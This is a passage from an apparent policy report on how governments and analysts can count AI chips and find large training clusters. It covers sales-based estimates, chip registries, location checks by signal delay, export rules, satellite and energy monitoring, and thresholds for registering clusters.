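The method is much less informative about companies outside the top few. Roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to owners that Epoch doesn't list separately. Tesla, for example, had 120,000 H100-equivalents for AI training in September 2025, which is public only because Tesla told its investors. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform 3.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, well over the 10^26 threshold. A private company that didn't disclose its chips could probably own a cluster of that size without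 being named in the dataset.

Epoch estimates that CoreWeave, which rents out its chips, owned 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, one of the narrowest ranges for any company. CoreWeave disclosed how many GPUs it had and how much power they drew when it went public, and it has reported its power capacity every quarter since. Epoch could also check the estimate against CoreWeave's rental income, which a company that keeps its chips for itself doesn't have. At typical rental prices, that many chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

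### Chips that companies design for themselves

These counts depend on a chip company selling to a buyer and reporting the sale to investors. But Google, which owns more AI compute than anyone else, designs most of its chips itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that TPUs account for almost 4 million of Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents.

The interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a difference of 1.4 million, which is more than twice what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. At the H100's 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, 1.4 million chips could perform about 4.3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, enough for about forty training runs of 10^26 operations each. Google almost certainly isn't hiding such runs, but the sales data couldn't confirm that or rule it out.

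Broadcom helps design Google's TPUs and supplies them to Google. Epoch uses Broadcom's disclosures to estimate that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025. Google received about 2 million TPUs that year, so they cost a little over $6,000 each. Epoch estimates that a company like CoreWeave pays $30,000–40,000 or more for an Nvidia GPU. A billion dollars could therefore buy about 160,000 TPUs or about 30,000 Nvidia GPUs, so an analyst who knows only Google's total spending on chips can't tell how many it bought. If Google ever dealt directly with the factories, analysts would also lose the Broadcom figures.

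TPUs become easier to count when Google lets other companies buy them. Broadcom told investors that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of the latest TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch took this to mean about one gigawatt of capacity in 2026, or roughly 600,000 chips (about 1.4 million H100-equivalents). Until then, Epoch had assumed that Google owned every TPU. It is still unclear who owns the ordered chips, because Anthropic's low capital spending in the first half of 2026 suggests that another company has paid for most of those delivered so far.

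Amazon also designs its own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia, though most of its AI compute still comes from Nvidia chips. Epoch attributes all Trainium and Inferentia chips to Amazon because it knows of no direct sales to anyone else. Its dataset leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design because there are far fewer of them. But Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, so Epoch's total for Meta is too low by an unknown amount.

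Google and Amazon don't run their own chip factories, so other companies in the supply chain could count their chips. The foundry that makes the chips, usually TSMC, knows how many silicon wafers it processed for each design, how many chips fit on a wafer and roughly what share of the chips work. A packaging company then joins each processor to its memory and can count the finished units. Memory manufacturers know how many stacks of high-bandwidth memory they delivered. Dividing that number by the number of stacks per chip gives an upper limit on production.

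In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose tracking chips and critical components from production onwards. They want governments to be able to halt training runs above a set size, and they take most of their mechanisms from work by Scher and Thiergart (2024) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Counting chips at the factory has appeal even for people who don't favour a pause, because it would cover TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs in the same way and the company making the count wouldn't be the one developing the models. But the count wouldn't show where chips go afterwards, since TSMC has no particular reason to know which data centre a chip ends up in or whether Google keeps it.

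The United States already requires foundries and packaging companies to do some checks on their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to new export rules, explains that they must presume certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and so subject to export controls, unless they can establish otherwise. In November 2026 the government made this presumption harder to overcome for some chip designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. The rules are meant to stop designers in risky countries from getting controlled chips made abroad. They don't provide a count of Google's TPUs, but requiring companies that already do these checks to report production by customer would be a fairly small step.

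### Registering individual chips

Sales estimates don't show where a chip goes after its first sale. Epoch estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China illegally in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies elsewhere in Asia. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia.

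In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed that the US government keep a registry of exported AI chips and inspect a random sample of them. Such a registry would work much like car registration. At the first sale, the seller records the chip's unique number and the buyer. A buyer who later resells the chip reports the new owner. When a chip breaks or wears out, the owner reports that too, preferably with proof of destruction, since otherwise an owner could easily explain a missing chip by claiming it was scrapped.

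Later versions are more ambitious. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues discussed an international registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report. Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed combining a global registry with checks on buyers' identities and on where chips are located after sale.

The inspections can be fairly cheap because random sampling is efficient. If a fraction *f* of a company's registered chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is:

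1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a company has 200,000 registered chips and 1% are missing. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips chosen at random from the registry has a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. Inspectors could also pick chips from the racks and look them up in the registry, which would reveal unregistered chips.

For an in-house cluster of Nvidia chips, this would be a large improvement on Epoch's estimates. Nvidia or the server manufacturer would make the first entry, so the regulator would have a count that didn't come from the developer. Chips that a company designs for itself need a different rule. Broadcom could register TPUs when it delivers them to Google, but a more general rule would have the packaging company register every finished AI chip, whoever ordered it.

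A registry built around sales would also miss transfers within a company, such as Google moving 50,000 TPUs from one campus to another. The owner would also have to report where the chips are, and update the location after every large move. In a joint venture, a register of legal owners might not list the developer at all. Outside investors will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion data centre, and already own part of Colossus 2, so it would be sensible to record the operator too.

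### Checking location by signal delay

Owners could falsify an address in the registry, so several proposals would have the chips help to confirm where they are. One way is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the message has to go there and back, each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

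greatest possible distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away. It might be in Malaysia or Indonesia, but it can't be in mainland China. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without copying the secret key or finding a faster connection than fibre. With servers in several places, the regulator can draw a circle around each one and narrow the chip's location to the area where the circles overlap.

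Signal delays can establish which country a chip is in, and often which region. They generally can't identify the building, because a single millisecond of delay in network equipment adds 100 kilometres to the radius. The method was designed to catch chips that have crossed a border. For a company's domestic clusters, it would be more useful to know whether 100,000 chips are on one campus or spread over four, but signal delays probably can't show this if the campuses are in the same region. Someone also has to manage the secret keys. Nvidia could do this for the chips it sells, but for TPUs the obvious candidate is Google, which would then be vouching for the location of its own hardware.

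Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require location verification on advanced chips before export, and require exporters to tell the government if they learn that chips have been diverted. If the bill hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters would have to reintroduce it. The Act would apply only to exports, so it wouldn't require location checks on chips that an American company installs in the United States.

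### The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026

Export controls already give the US government some information about who holds chips abroad. The Commerce Department extended these controls on November 19, 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

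The first part of the rule concerns Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries' data centres. The bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in countries such as Malaysia. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

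"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800, so:

chips at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That threshold is low, since 760 H100s at 40% utilisation would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule also closes some loopholes. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres sharing work over a network count as one. An operator that starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived needs a licence at that point, and operators already serving them have 90 days to get one.

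But the 12 million units measure only what a data centre provides to companies from the listed countries. An American developer isn't one of those companies, so it could fill an overseas data centre with a million H100s to train its own models without coming any closer to the threshold.

The second part of the rule, which is more relevant to American developers, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of smuggling. Exporters don't need a licence if the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as they report the transaction. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly.

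Suppose Meta builds a data centre in Malaysia and fills it with Nvidia chips. Whoever exports the chips has to report the shipments. If each report gives the number and type of chips and the site, an official could add up the monthly totals to get a reasonable count of what Meta has received there. If the exporter is Nvidia or a server manufacturer, the record comes from someone other than Meta. But if Google ships its own TPUs to its data centre in Singapore, it may well be the exporter and would then be reporting on itself. In both cases, delivery records don't show what the chips are doing a year later.

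If Meta builds in Ireland or Japan instead, the new country rule doesn't apply, and there would be no such reports. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it requires no licence or report when Nvidia sells chips to an American company for use in the United States, however many it sells. It therefore wouldn't apply if Meta built in Ohio, and it doesn't apply to the largest known in-house cluster, which is in Memphis.

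The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, might have revealed more. It offered American companies and some from allied countries a single authorisation to build data centres around the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In return, a company could place no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside a group of close allies. Checking that limit requires knowing the total, so companies that wanted the authorisation would have needed a figure for all their chips, including those at home. The government never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. For clusters in the United States, outsiders have only estimates of what the whole company owns, and have to look at the data centres themselves to find out where the chips are.

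## Finding and measuring data centres from outside

Analysts usually first hear of a large data centre from the company building it or from the local press. Epoch AI publishes the most detailed free map of these sites, which started in November 2025 with just over a dozen data centres and had 96 by early December 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff find a site and estimate its power capacity and the number of chips it holds. They don't need the owner's cooperation, and the method works the same way whether the owner rents the chips out or uses them itself.

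### Finding the site

When an announcement names only a city or county, Epoch's analysts search free, low-resolution satellite images for newly cleared land and buy sharper images of anything promising. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large clearing there and recognised the buildings because they resembled Amazon's in Indiana. Big sites also tend to be near one another. While studying Prometheus, a campus Meta is building in an Ohio business park, Epoch came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres it hadn't known about.

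A data centre can look like a warehouse from above. Epoch looks for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, all close to the same building. In hot countries the substation may be indoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Most of these features are visible at a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel, but counting the small fans on some cooling units requires 30 centimetres or better.

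Permits provide much of the information missing from the images. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a data centre in the United States normally needs an air-quality permit. The application may state the number and size of the generators, the number of buildings and the owner. Many owners install enough backup to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity is a useful first estimate of the site's power demand. This estimate is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have backup for only part of their load. Gas turbines need permits too. Tax agreements and grid operators' announcements of large new loads sometimes provide another figure for a site's power demand.

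Images can show whether a company is keeping to the plans in its permits and press releases. In October 2024, the Emirati company Khazna said its new data centre in Ajman would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025, it announced that the steel structures were complete. But a satellite image from April 3 in the Federation's report shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

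Ordinary images are less useful once a data centre is finished, because little changes on the outside. Thermal images can show whether the machines are running. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones, and the British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. Its images have a resolution of 3.5 metres, enough to tell one large building from another. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu says a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* describes an image from the company's previous satellite that shows heat from a cryptocurrency mine in Texas. An AI data centre would also give off heat, so a thermal image alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

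These methods work best when somebody already has a lead. The Federation's report expresses doubt that satellite images can reliably find data centres from scratch. This limitation matters most for international agreements, because a government might hide a site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing such agreements. Six would use satellites to look for hidden computing capacity, and five would monitor power consumption. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says satellite images would probably be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites, and warns that they could miss data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden.

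An American company has a much harder time hiding a large site because it needs local permits, a power supply and usually outside investors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* also points out that the cooling equipment is too big to conceal. Smaller sites are easier to overlook, and Epoch acknowledges that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

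### From cooling equipment to chips

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power the chips can draw. Epoch collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, size, and the number and diameter of its fans. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch used these features to estimate the towers' combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow listed in the building's permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

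The next step is to estimate the power available to the computers themselves, called IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch then converts power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads in this formula cover everything else that draws IT power, such as ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. For chips that Nvidia doesn't make, Epoch uses a combined figure of 1.74. A chip rated at 700 watts would need about 1,220 watts of IT power, so 100 megawatts could run about 82,000 such chips.

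To use this formula, Epoch has to know which chips a data centre contains. It usually doesn't, so it looks up which chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that in September 2026 the whole site had 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 840 per megawatt. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch expects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2,290 per megawatt, presumably because Google will install newer TPUs. Getting the chip generation wrong could cause a larger error than misjudging the cooling. Because Epoch infers the chips from what the owner was acquiring, the site estimates also aren't fully independent of the chip counts based on sales, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were.

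Epoch thinks that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Omaha, that would mean a range of about 170 to 330 megawatts. The cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference figures Epoch had for comparison, but Epoch had adjusted the model using those same figures, so it may do worse on new sites. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts.

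The largest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch therefore combines several sources where it can. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, it had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147. Competent analysts can still disagree. Data Center Richness notes in *Data Centers 2026* that Epoch had Amazon's Indiana campus reaching one gigawatt before any other site, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

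A power estimate that could be off by a factor of 1.4 is accurate enough for some purposes. If Google used the whole Omaha site for one training run, at 40% utilisation and in 8-bit arithmetic, it could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. With that error, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.7 × 10^27, which is still well above the 10^26 threshold. The error matters more for working out which company has more compute, or whether a company's sites account for all the chips it bought.

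### How complete the public data are

Before Epoch's map, the main public source was the list of about 500 AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues compiled up to March 2025. They searched the web for every 12-day period since 2019 and had a language model extract the names of possible clusters from more than 20,000 websites. This produced about 2,500 candidates, which they checked by hand. The final list covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance.

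Coverage was also very uneven. The list included about 43% of the H100s that Meta had reported, about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. It had 95,000 TPUs out of at least 4 million, or less than 3%. Pilz and colleagues also tried to match the 25 largest known training runs to clusters on the list. They found a plausible match for 12, but in three cases the cluster was on the list only because the developer had described it when publishing the model. The matches included Grok-3 and Llama 3.1, which xAI and Meta trained on clusters they had publicised. They found no match for Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o or any Claude model.

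The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the Top500, was little help. Entry is voluntary and requires running a benchmark on a machine that could be earning money. The benchmark measures 64-bit arithmetic, while AI mostly uses 16-bit or less, so a good score is weak evidence of a cluster's value for AI. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid American sanctions.

Companies that announce a cluster often mention only their largest and leave its exact size vague, so that competitors can't tell how much compute they have. Chip sellers like to advertise their customers' successes, but Google had no such reason to publicise its TPUs, since at the time it used nearly all of them in its own data centres. An in-house cluster of self-designed chips was therefore about the least likely kind to appear on the list. *GPU Clusters*, the later online version by Pilz, Rahman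 and colleagues, gives September 2025 as the date of its last update.

Epoch's map covers much more than the older list because it doesn't depend on companies announcing their clusters. Epoch estimates that on December 3, 2026, the map's 96 sites held 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It puts their combined IT power at 15.1 gigawatts. The fifth-largest site by compute, a Google data centre in Pryor, Oklahoma, has an estimated 637,000 H100-equivalents and is the kind of site the older list tended to miss.

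Epoch's map is still missing roughly half the world's AI compute. Most of the sites on it are in the United States, and Epoch generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. The map therefore shows only some of the places where a company like Google, which has been building data centres for two decades, could train a model.

### Energy and environmental reports

Satellite images show how much power a site could use. Epoch estimates that average consumption is 60–80% of capacity. Electricity records would show the actual figure, but utilities normally keep them confidential. Several laws and proposals, motivated mainly by concern about electricity prices and the environment, would make data-centre operators report their consumption.

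The most relevant American proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, which Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in June 2026. A 2024 version would have let companies choose whether to report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The new bill would require every AI data centre above 50 megawatts to report to the Environmental Protection Agency each year, and the agency could fine operators whose reports were more than six months late. According to PolicyRisk, the reports would cover energy, water, pollution, electronic waste, noise and light. Like the Chip Security Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it, but the sponsors' party will control the House after that.

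Another bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4213, would require operators to report each year to the state on every data centre with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, doesn't need to wait for either bill. In March 2026 it started voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each for the energy use of at least one data centre, along with details of its servers and cooling. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) reported in April that the agency also planned a mandatory survey. The agency's administrator said in a letter that a second round of pilots in at least three more states would come first. How useful the survey will be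 to outsiders depends on what the agency publishes. It releases figures for individual power stations, but only totals for many of its other surveys.

States mostly treat data centres as large electricity users. Texas, for example, passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, which covers new users of 75 megawatts or more. Applicants must tell the utility about their backup generators and any similar request they have made elsewhere in the state, since companies often apply in several places and build in one.

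Under the European Union's energy-efficiency directive and a 2024 regulation, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power already report every year to a European database. They give their floor area, IT power, energy and water use, and how much heat they reuse. As adopted, the regulation keeps the figures for individual data centres confidential and has the Commission publish only combined figures.

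| Source | Threshold | What operators report | Who sees it | Status, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act (US) | Above 50 MW | Energy, water, pollution and other effects, yearly | Environmental Protection Agency; public, except confidential business data | Bill |
| S. 4213 (US) | 25 MW peak demand | Yearly report on each data centre | State governments | Bill |
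| EIA survey (US) | None announced | Energy sources and use, servers, cooling | EIA; form of publication undecided | Voluntary pilots; mandatory survey planned |
| Senate Bill 6 (Texas) | 75 MW, new users | Backup generators, duplicate requests | Utility and state authorities | In force |
| EU reporting scheme | 500 kW of IT power | Floor area, IT power, energy, water, reused heat | Commission and national governments; public sees combined figures | In force |

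A data centre just below the American bill's threshold could complete a very large training run without filing a report. Suppose it draws about 50 megawatts in total and needs 1.4 watts for every watt of IT power. With the same mix of chips as at Abilene, it would hold about 44,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 operations in 33 days at 40% utilisation. A site at the EU's threshold of 500 kilowatts of IT power would hold only about 620 H100-equivalents with the same chips, and would need more than six years to perform 10^26 operations.

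Energy reports also cover a whole year and a whole site. They could show that a data centre was busy, but electricity use isn't proportional to computation. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts the consumption of idle AI chips at 20–25% of full power.

### Who is using the site, and for what

Epoch's entry for Omaha lists Google as the owner of the chips and Google DeepMind as the user, which it marks "speculative". Google could equally be using some of the chips for cloud customers or YouTube, and the roof would look the same. Epoch says the arrangement between the owner and the AI company is often secret at rented sites.

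Power use might show whether a site is training models or serving them. A large training run keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, so its hourly power use looks like a steady industrial load. Demand from inference depends more on when people are awake. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes fleets of machines speeding up together as users open the same AI assistant at the start of the working day.

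A reasonable first guess is that flat power use indicates training and a daily cycle indicates inference. But a company can easily keep its power use flat without training anything, by serving users in many time zones or giving idle chips overnight jobs. *From Barrier to Bridge* also says that much inference may share campuses with training, in which case the meter would show only their combined power use.

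Faster changes in power use are more revealing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1, when the data centre's power use rose or fell suddenly by tens of megawatts as many chips started or paused together. Kimpson and colleagues look for a similar but faster rhythm. Their method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the method detected only a third of the simulated training runs, and with one every two seconds it did no better than chance.

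The clearest sign of training is a rhythm in power use that is too fast to appear in the data outsiders normally have. Electricity bills typically rely on readings every 15 minutes or every hour, and even 20 thermal images a day would be more than an hour apart. Grid operators have much faster instruments at some substations, so a utility might be able to record the rhythm without entering the site. That would provide an outside record of an in-house cluster's activity, unless the owner generates its own power.

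Even with a fast meter, a regulator would have to allow for false alarms. In April 2026, Ansari noted that no published study had measured how often power-based detection mistakes other work for training. Kimpson and colleagues have since set a false-alarm rate for their method, but only against simulated inference. They also warn that some inference, such as testing a model on a large batch of questions, has a rhythm like that of training.

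The size of a training run is even harder to see. At 40% utilisation, the Omaha site could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations in a year. Google could use them for one run or for fifty runs of 10^26 operations each, and the site's annual electricity use could be the same. It could also split a single run between Omaha and several other sites, and none of the sites would stand out.

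## Requiring owners to register large clusters

A government can require anyone with a large cluster to declare it, instead of estimating how many chips a company has. This is the most direct approach for in-house clusters, because the duty falls on whoever possesses the machines, whether or not they have customers. The US government came close to setting up such a register between 2023 and 2025.

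### The American attempt

Executive Order 14110 required reports on hardware as well as on training runs. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) covered companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power, even if they had never trained a model.

The order left the exact definition of such a cluster to the Secretary of Commerce but included a temporary one. A cluster counted if its machines were all in one data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second when training AI.

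On January 26, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, very capable general-purpose models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) described a new requirement to share safety tests and other vital information. The bureau chose companies by the models they were working on, so the survey could cover those that trained models on their own machines, such as Google and Meta, but may have missed companies that only owned the hardware.

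In September 2024 the bureau proposed making the survey a regular requirement. Its draft rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), kept the computing threshold at 10^20 operations per second, raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre.

Suppose that in March 2025 a company had planned to install 150,000 H100s over the summer. Under the draft rule, it would have had to email the bureau by April 15, since each quarterly notice had to include plans for the next six months. The bureau would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. It would have had another 14 days to complete any answers the bureau found incomplete, and seven days to clarify anything still unclear. After that, it would have had to write to the bureau every quarter, even if only to confirm that it had nothing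 new to report, until it had sent seven such confirmations in a row.

The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. According to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a company that didn't comply risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison for those responsible. A single H100 costs about three times that fine, so only the prison term was likely to deter anyone.

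The draft rule had two weaknesses as a register of hardware. The order applied to anyone who possessed a cluster, but the rule covered only "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. An owner that bought nothing more for seven quarters could have dropped out of the system while its cluster was still running. The rule also listed four topics that the bureau's questions had to cover, and all four concerned models: how the company trained them, who held their weights, how they performed in safety tests, and any other risks. The bureau could have asked about a cluster's location and speed, as the order intended, but the rule didn't require it to.

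The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and paused all pending regulations for review. Robusto thought the proposal was unlikely to survive in its existing form, partly because some Republicans in Congress objected to its legal basis (*Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*).

Later federal measures have dealt with large clusters only indirectly. A draft export rule would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world. According to PYMNTS, approval would have depended partly on how much computing power the buyer wanted, so officials would have learned about large foreign clusters before the chips left. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). The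 export rule of November 2026 produces records of some shipments abroad, but not of clusters in the United States.

The compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act, 10^25 operations, applies to models rather than to clusters. The EU's energy database records the IT power of data centres of almost any size, but officials can't tell from that figure which chips a data centre contains.

### How large is 10^20 operations per second?

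An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so:

chips at the threshold = 10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s

An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so about 50,500 of them would reach the threshold. The draft rule counted operations "for AI training" but didn't specify the number format. Developers now do some of their training in 8-bit, so an owner of 75,000 H100s could have argued that it had to register or that it didn't. A future register could avoid this ambiguity by using total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the export controls, which gives an H100 nearly the same score in both formats.

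No owner would cross the threshold by accident, because the 50,500 to 101,000 H100s needed to reach it cost between $1.6 billion and $3.1 billion, at about $31,000 per chip. When the bureau made its proposal, the threshold was also well above the speed of most existing clusters. The fastest AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues knew of in June 2024 was a Meta cluster with 24,576 H100s and a speed of 2.43 × 10^19 operations per second, about a quarter of the threshold.

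Meta's cluster was nonetheless fast enough for a training run that the same rule would have covered. At 35% utilisation, it would reach 10^26 operations in:

10^26 ÷ (2.43 × 10^19 × 0.35) ≈ 1.18 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 136 days

The two thresholds in the rule therefore didn't match. A cluster at the hardware threshold could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40% utilisation. To cover every cluster that could complete such a run within 90 days, the bureau would have needed a threshold of about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, or 32,500 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A developer using a cluster below the hardware threshold would still have had to report the run. But the hardware duty is most useful when a developer fails to report a run, and the government might not have known that this smaller cluster existed.

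Since then, clusters have outgrown the threshold. By March 2025, Colossus was about twice as fast as the draft rule's threshold. Google's data centre in Pryor, Oklahoma, only the fifth-largest on Epoch AI's map, is now six to thirteen times as fast as the threshold, depending on the number format. A fixed hardware threshold covers more companies every year. The order provided for regular updates, and the bureau expected to use them to limit the number of companies affected. But raising the threshold in step with the largest clusters would be a mistake, because a cluster that could complete a given training run in 2024 can still complete it now.

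### Company totals and very low thresholds

Later proposals have moved away from the 2024 rule. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the total extent of their infrastructure. They don't propose a threshold, and a company could comply by submitting a short table.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It proposes a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Each country would have to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and those clusters could operate only in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Private companies could keep their data centres.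 The register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and each country would update it at least every 90 days. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials had certified its destruction.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 chips based on their limits on training. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Somebody with an unregistered cluster could therefore do a small run without approval, but a prohibited one would be impractical. The chips would cost about $500,000, so the duty to register would affect few private individuals, but it would affect many universities and small companies because a single rack of recent Nvidia chips can exceed the threshold.

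| Proposal | Threshold, in H100s at 16-bit | Which machines count together | What the register would contain | Updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order 14110, temporary definition | About 101,000 | Those in one data centre, linked at over 100 Gbit/s | Existence, location, total computing power | Not specified |
| Draft rule of 2024 | About 101,000 | Those linked by data-centre networking at over 300 Gbit/s | New and planned clusters, answers to the bureau's questions | Quarterly |
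| Pilz and colleagues | None proposed | All of a company's machines | Performance of the largest systems, total infrastructure | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 | Those at one site, linked at over 25 Gbit/s, or working together | Location, type, number, serial numbers, connections | At least every 90 days |

The 16-chip threshold only makes sense as part of a near-total halt to AI development. At that threshold, a government that wants to know who can train frontier models would collect thousands of entries it didn't need. Small clusters are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to locate, and those with 10,000 probably easy too, but they concede that they are unsure about 1,000 and that it may become quite difficult below 100.

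A threshold of about 10,000 H100s seems a reasonable compromise for domestic oversight. A cluster of that size would take 146 days to perform 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, or 293 days in 16-bit. The register would include nearly every cluster that could complete such a run in a practical time, and outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing a missing one.

### What counts as one cluster

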